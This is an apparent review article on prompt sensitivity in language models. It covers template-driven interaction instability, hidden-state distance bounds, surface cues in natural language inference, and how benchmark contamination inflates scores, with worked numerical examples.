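The interactions always add up exactly to the model's score. This is true of any function, so it doesn't show that a model works by combining words in this way. Better evidence is that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to reproduce the scores closely, including the scores for questions with hidden words.

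To compare two templates, Qin and colleagues divide the difference between an interaction's two values by their average size:

change = |*I*<sub>1</sub> − *I*<sub>2</sub>| / ((|*I*<sub>1</sub>| + |*I*<sub>2</sub>|) / 2)

The result is 0 if the interaction stays the same and 2 if its sign reverses. In the question "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs?", changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template moved the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" from 0.624 to 0.608, which gives a result of 0.03. The same edit moved the interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and the option "dogs" from 0.518 to −0.059, which gives a result of 2. A model's sensitivity is the average result for its strong interactions, those more than about a tenth as strong as the strongest.

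Qin and colleagues tested 50 open models on ARC and MMLU with five templates that differed only in capitalization, colons and option markers. Sensitivity ranged from 1.27 for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters to 1.75 for the base Mistral 7B. Even a sensitivity of 1.27 corresponds to an interaction about 4.5 times as strong under one template as under another.

When a new template changed the answer, about half of the strong interactions reversed sign, and only 3% to 7% kept both their sign and roughly their size. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of them reversed sign or changed in size by at least a factor of two. Accuracy and counts of changed answers don't measure this instability.

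But it's unclear how much hidden instability of this kind matters. Qin and colleagues calculate the interactions from questions in which placeholder tokens replace some of the words, which no user would send. A model could be unstable on these questions but stable on complete ones. Still, models with higher interaction sensitivity tended to give less consistent answers, so the measure reflects ordinary behaviour to some extent.

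### Four influences on interaction sensitivity

Qin and colleagues found that sensitivity tends to be lower in models that are instruction-tuned, larger or dense, and when the prompt includes examples. Instruction tuning lowered the sensitivity of Llama 3 8B from 1.66 to 1.47, and it also lowered sensitivity in nearly all the other pairs of base and tuned models.

The effect of size is clearest in the Qwen models. The table gives the sensitivity of the instruction-tuned versions on ARC.

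| Weights | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 billion | 1.669 | 1.684 | 1.668 |
| 1.5 to 1.7 billion | 1.477 | 1.676 | 1.639 |
| 3 to 4 billion | | 1.606 | 1.484 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 1.368 | 1.565 | 1.499 |
| 14 billion | | 1.454 | 1.425 |
| 32 billion | | 1.430 | 1.406 |
| 72 billion | 1.304 | 1.268 | |

Larger models were less sensitive in all three generations, with one small exception in Qwen3. But newer generations were not consistently less sensitive than older ones. The Qwen2 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters were less sensitive than models of similar size in both later generations. The instruction-tuned OLMo 7B was also slightly less sensitive than OLMo 2 7B (1.59 against 1.63), while Llama 3 8B was less sensitive than Llama 2 7B (1.47 against 1.69).

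The consistent benefit of size that Qin and colleagues found seems to conflict with the mixed results of other tests. A likely reason is that they used probabilities rather than written answers. Seleznyov and colleagues had also found a benefit of size when using probabilities.

A dense model uses all its weights for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, called experts. The instruction-tuned mixture-of-experts Qwen3 has 30 billion weights but uses only 3 billion per token. Its sensitivity was 1.58, compared with 1.48 for the dense version with 4 billion weights. Qin and colleagues suggest that a small change in the template can send the same question to different experts. They didn't test this directly, and the comparison slightly favours the dense model because it uses more weights per token.

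Adding examples reduced sensitivity in every model they tested, and the first example made the largest difference for most models. Zhuo and colleagues found the same pattern for Qwen1.5. However, the few-shot prompts in the paper also include an instruction to reply with a single letter, which its basic zero-shot templates lack. That instruction may have caused part of the drop in sensitivity between zero and one example.

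### Why interactions of many words stay unstable

All four influences mainly stabilized interactions between few words, which were already the most stable. Qin and colleagues sort interactions by the share of the question's words they involve. In the question about eggs, which has 13 words including the options, "few" means up to four and "many" means at least nine. Interactions between many words were the most sensitive to the template, and hardly any of the four influences made them more stable.

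Qin and colleagues conclude that stable interactions between a few words are easier for a model to learn, which makes sense given how often such combinations occur. "Lay" and "eggs" appear together in thousands of texts with different layouts, so training can make the pair's effect the same in any layout. A particular combination of nine words may never occur twice, so more training text or a larger model would help far more with the pair than with the nine words.

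But part of the pattern may come from how the interactions are calculated. The formula combines four outputs for a two-word interaction and 512 for a nine-word one. If a new template shifted each output independently by a typical amount *s*, the two-word interaction would shift by about 2*s* and the nine-word one by about 23*s*. Real shifts aren't independent, because the altered questions share many words, but small fluctuations can still add up. If most of a nine-word interaction is noise, the outputs would have to become much steadier before its relative change fell noticeably.

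If the pattern is real, it is one way accuracy could rise without robustness. Many test items need only a few words, such as "warm" and "funny" in a film review, and a model can get better at those while remaining unreliable on items that depend on most of a sentence, such as the HANS pairs, which differ in who did what to whom. Qin and colleagues didn't test whether the items that depend on many words are also the ones whose answers change. That test would show more about accuracy than the averages do.

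### Distances between prompts inside the model

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, look at the model's hidden state instead, the list of numbers that each layer passes on to the next. Two prompts with the same meaning produce two hidden states, *h*<sub>0</sub> and *h*<sub>1</sub>. The log probability of the correct answer is a smooth function of the hidden state, so for a small difference its change is approximately

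ln *p*(*h*<sub>1</sub>) − ln *p*(*h*<sub>0</sub>) ≈ *g* · (*h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>0</sub>)

Here *g* is the gradient, which shows how strongly the log probability responds to each number in the hidden state. The dot product on the right equals the length of *g* times the length of the difference times the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine is never above 1 or below −1, so

|ln *p*(*h*<sub>1</sub>) − ln *p*(*h*<sub>0</sub>)| ≤ ‖*g*‖ × ‖*h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>0</sub>‖

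up to the error of the approximation. If the two hidden states are close together, the probabilities must be similar. Liu and Chu argue that language models don't bring prompts with the same meaning close enough for this to happen. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between such prompts grew from nearly 0 in the first layer to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank through the layers, but not by enough to keep the bound low.

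The change can be small even when the bound is high. Suppose the gradient is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. A difference of (3, 4) has length 5 and changes the log probability by 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5, which equals the bound. A difference of (4, −3) has the same length and therefore the same bound, but it changes the log probability by 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. The approximation is also meant for small differences, and 70 may well be too large.

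Liu and Chu contrast this growth with an image classifier, which brought pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. But they scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, which limits distances to 2. They can't have done the same for the language models, where they report a distance of 70. Some of the growth may therefore come from hidden states getting larger from layer to layer.

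Liu and Chu tested eleven small models, with up to 4 billion parameters, on four multiple-choice datasets and a set of open-ended instructions. Within each model series, models with a higher average bound also had a higher PromptSensiScore, though no series had more than three models. Typing errors usually shifted the hidden states more than errors in spacing, capitalization or punctuation did, and replacing up to three words with synonyms shifted them least. Liu and Chu attribute this to tokenization, which splits a misspelt word into unfamiliar pieces, whereas a synonym leaves the rest of the prompt intact.

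To test whether distance causes the changes, the researchers replaced one prompt's hidden state with the other's at a chosen layer and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5 4B on ARC-Challenge, the average difference in log probability was 2.49 without the replacement. It fell to 1.66 with the replacement a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 halfway and 0.73 at three quarters. A difference of 2.49 means that one probability is 12 times the other, and a difference of 0.73 means that it is about twice the other.

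This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because any effect of the prompt on the answer has to pass through the hidden states. Making them equal should therefore reduce the difference whatever its cause. Replacing them later also leaves fewer layers in which they can diverge again. The experiment doesn't show why the model represented the two prompts differently.

Two other results count against distance as the main cause. Qin and colleagues measured the distance between final hidden states for 15 base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning reduced this distance in only nine of the 15 pairs, although nearly all the tuned models had steadier interactions. Sadrieh tested CoIN, an existing method that trains models to bring together the hidden states for different wordings of the same item, and found that it didn't reliably steady their answers. This second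 result is not conclusive, because CoIN seems to have aligned the hidden states of the answers rather than those of the prompts.

### Why templates move the outputs more than questions do

Liu and Chu also measured how much of the variation in the models' logits came from the template and how much from the question. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting its scores into probabilities. The template accounted for more of the variation than the question in all but the two smallest GPT-2 models.

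This may be an effect of how the templates end, which would be less worrying than if the models hardly took the question into account. Some of the twelve templates end in "Answer:", which makes a letter the natural next token. Others stop after the last option, where a model might well begin a new line or a sentence. The template can therefore raise or lower the logits of all the answer letters together, as in this invented case.

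| Template | Logit of A | Logit of B | Preferred letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in "Answer:" | 12 | 14 | B |
| Ends after the last option | 3 | 5 | B |

The template moves both logits by 9, but B's logit stays 2 higher, so the model answers B each time. The answer can change only if the template shifts the two logits by different amounts. Contextual calibration corrects an unequal shift when it is the same for every item, but Sadrieh's results suggest that much of the remaining effect varies from item to item.

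A template can thus dominate the logits without dominating the answers. It still causes trouble for a tester who compares raw probabilities between templates.

### Surface cues in the test items

The way a model processes the template can't explain why its score falls when the item itself changes. An older explanation, still relevant here, is that the model may rely on surface cues, such as the word "cat" in SNLI, that stop working after the change.

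In natural language inference, the correct answer is often "contradiction" when the second sentence contains a negation. Suppose the first sentence is "Guests can swim at the hotel" and the second is "The hotel has no pool". A model that answers "contradiction" whenever the second sentence contains "no" gets this right. If the first sentence becomes "The hotel closed its only pool for good and filled it in", the second follows from it, but the model still answers "contradiction".

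Learning such cues can raise accuracy without improving anything else. Suppose 60% of the items in a test contain a useful cue, and a model gets 80% of those and 70% of the others right, for an accuracy of 76%. If it learns to use the cues better and gets 95% of the items with a cue right, its accuracy rises to 85%, but it still scores 70% on the items without one.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested eight large language models by removing different kinds of words from MNLI items. In the three most robust models, answers were more robust on items that can be solved from the second sentence alone. Removing function words, the small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "not", reversed this advantage. That would make sense if negations were among the cues in the second sentence, since many negations are function words.

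The researchers also wrote 368 new items, some in the style of MNLI and some without its cues, and had people check them. All eight models showed the same pattern on these items, which they can't have memorised. Prompted models therefore rely on some of the same cues as fine-tuned models, even without fine-tuning on MNLI.

These results also make robustness tests harder to interpret, because a surface cue can make a model look robust as well as fragile. For example, a model that relies on "not" will pass any typo test that leaves "not" intact. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* concludes that keeping the same answer after a change proves neither understanding nor memorisation, because the result depends on which cues the change leaves in place. Surface cues in the items can't explain why replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS" in the prompt changes a model's reply, because the items stay the same.

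### Test items seen in training

Memorised test items can also make an accuracy drop look larger than it is. Suppose that, without memorisation, a model would score 70% on a set of original items and 66% on the altered versions. If it has memorised the answers to a random fifth of the originals, but this doesn't help on the altered versions, its original score rises to 76% while its altered score stays at 66%. The drop grows from 4 points to 10, even though the model is no worse at handling altered text.

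Researchers have tested how large the gain can be by deliberately adding test items to the training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B either on 15,000 clean samples or on a smaller mixture that included three copies of six mathematics and science benchmarks. The average score on those benchmarks was 42.5% with the clean data and 53.3% with the mixture. The score on the 2025 AIME competition rose from 21.7% to 40.0%, while the score on another competition set didn't change.

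Larger models may gain more from leaked test items. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained models from scratch on text containing up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, and with the same number of copies, loss on the test problems fell more for larger models. If this also holds for language understanding, a larger model could score higher on an old test set without doing better on new or altered items. But the largest model had only 344 million weights, and a test set may occur far fewer than 100 times in real training data.

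For public models, testers usually have to infer leakage from the gap between scores on original and reworded questions. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse on paraphrased ARC questions than on the originals. This could be due to memorised questions, sensitivity to wording, or both. Language models wrote the paraphrases, so some may also have been harder or less clear than the originals.

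*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) addressed part of this problem by first measuring the effects of known leaks. The researchers fine-tuned 74 versions of Llama 2 7B on the original test items, paraphrases of them or, as a control, only legitimate training data. They then compared how 47 public models did on original and paraphrased items. Leakage raised scores by similar amounts across these models and rarely changed their order. This makes the rankings more trustworthy, but the scores can still overstate the share of such problems a model can solve.

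If a model has memorised test items, rewording them should mostly turn its right answers into wrong ones. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) also found many cases of the reverse, in which models failed the original question but answered a paraphrase correctly. A tester who counts only the right answers lost to rewording can therefore mistake sensitivity to wording for leakage.

Counting changes in both directions gives a rough way to separate memorisation from ordinary sensitivity to wording. Suppose that after 100 items are reworded, a model gets 12 wrong that it had answered correctly and 9 right that it had answered incorrectly. Memorisation of the original items can't explain the 9 gains. If ordinary sensitivity to wording produces about as many losses as gains, it also explains about 9 of the losses, leaving only about 3 that might be due to memorisation or harder paraphrases.
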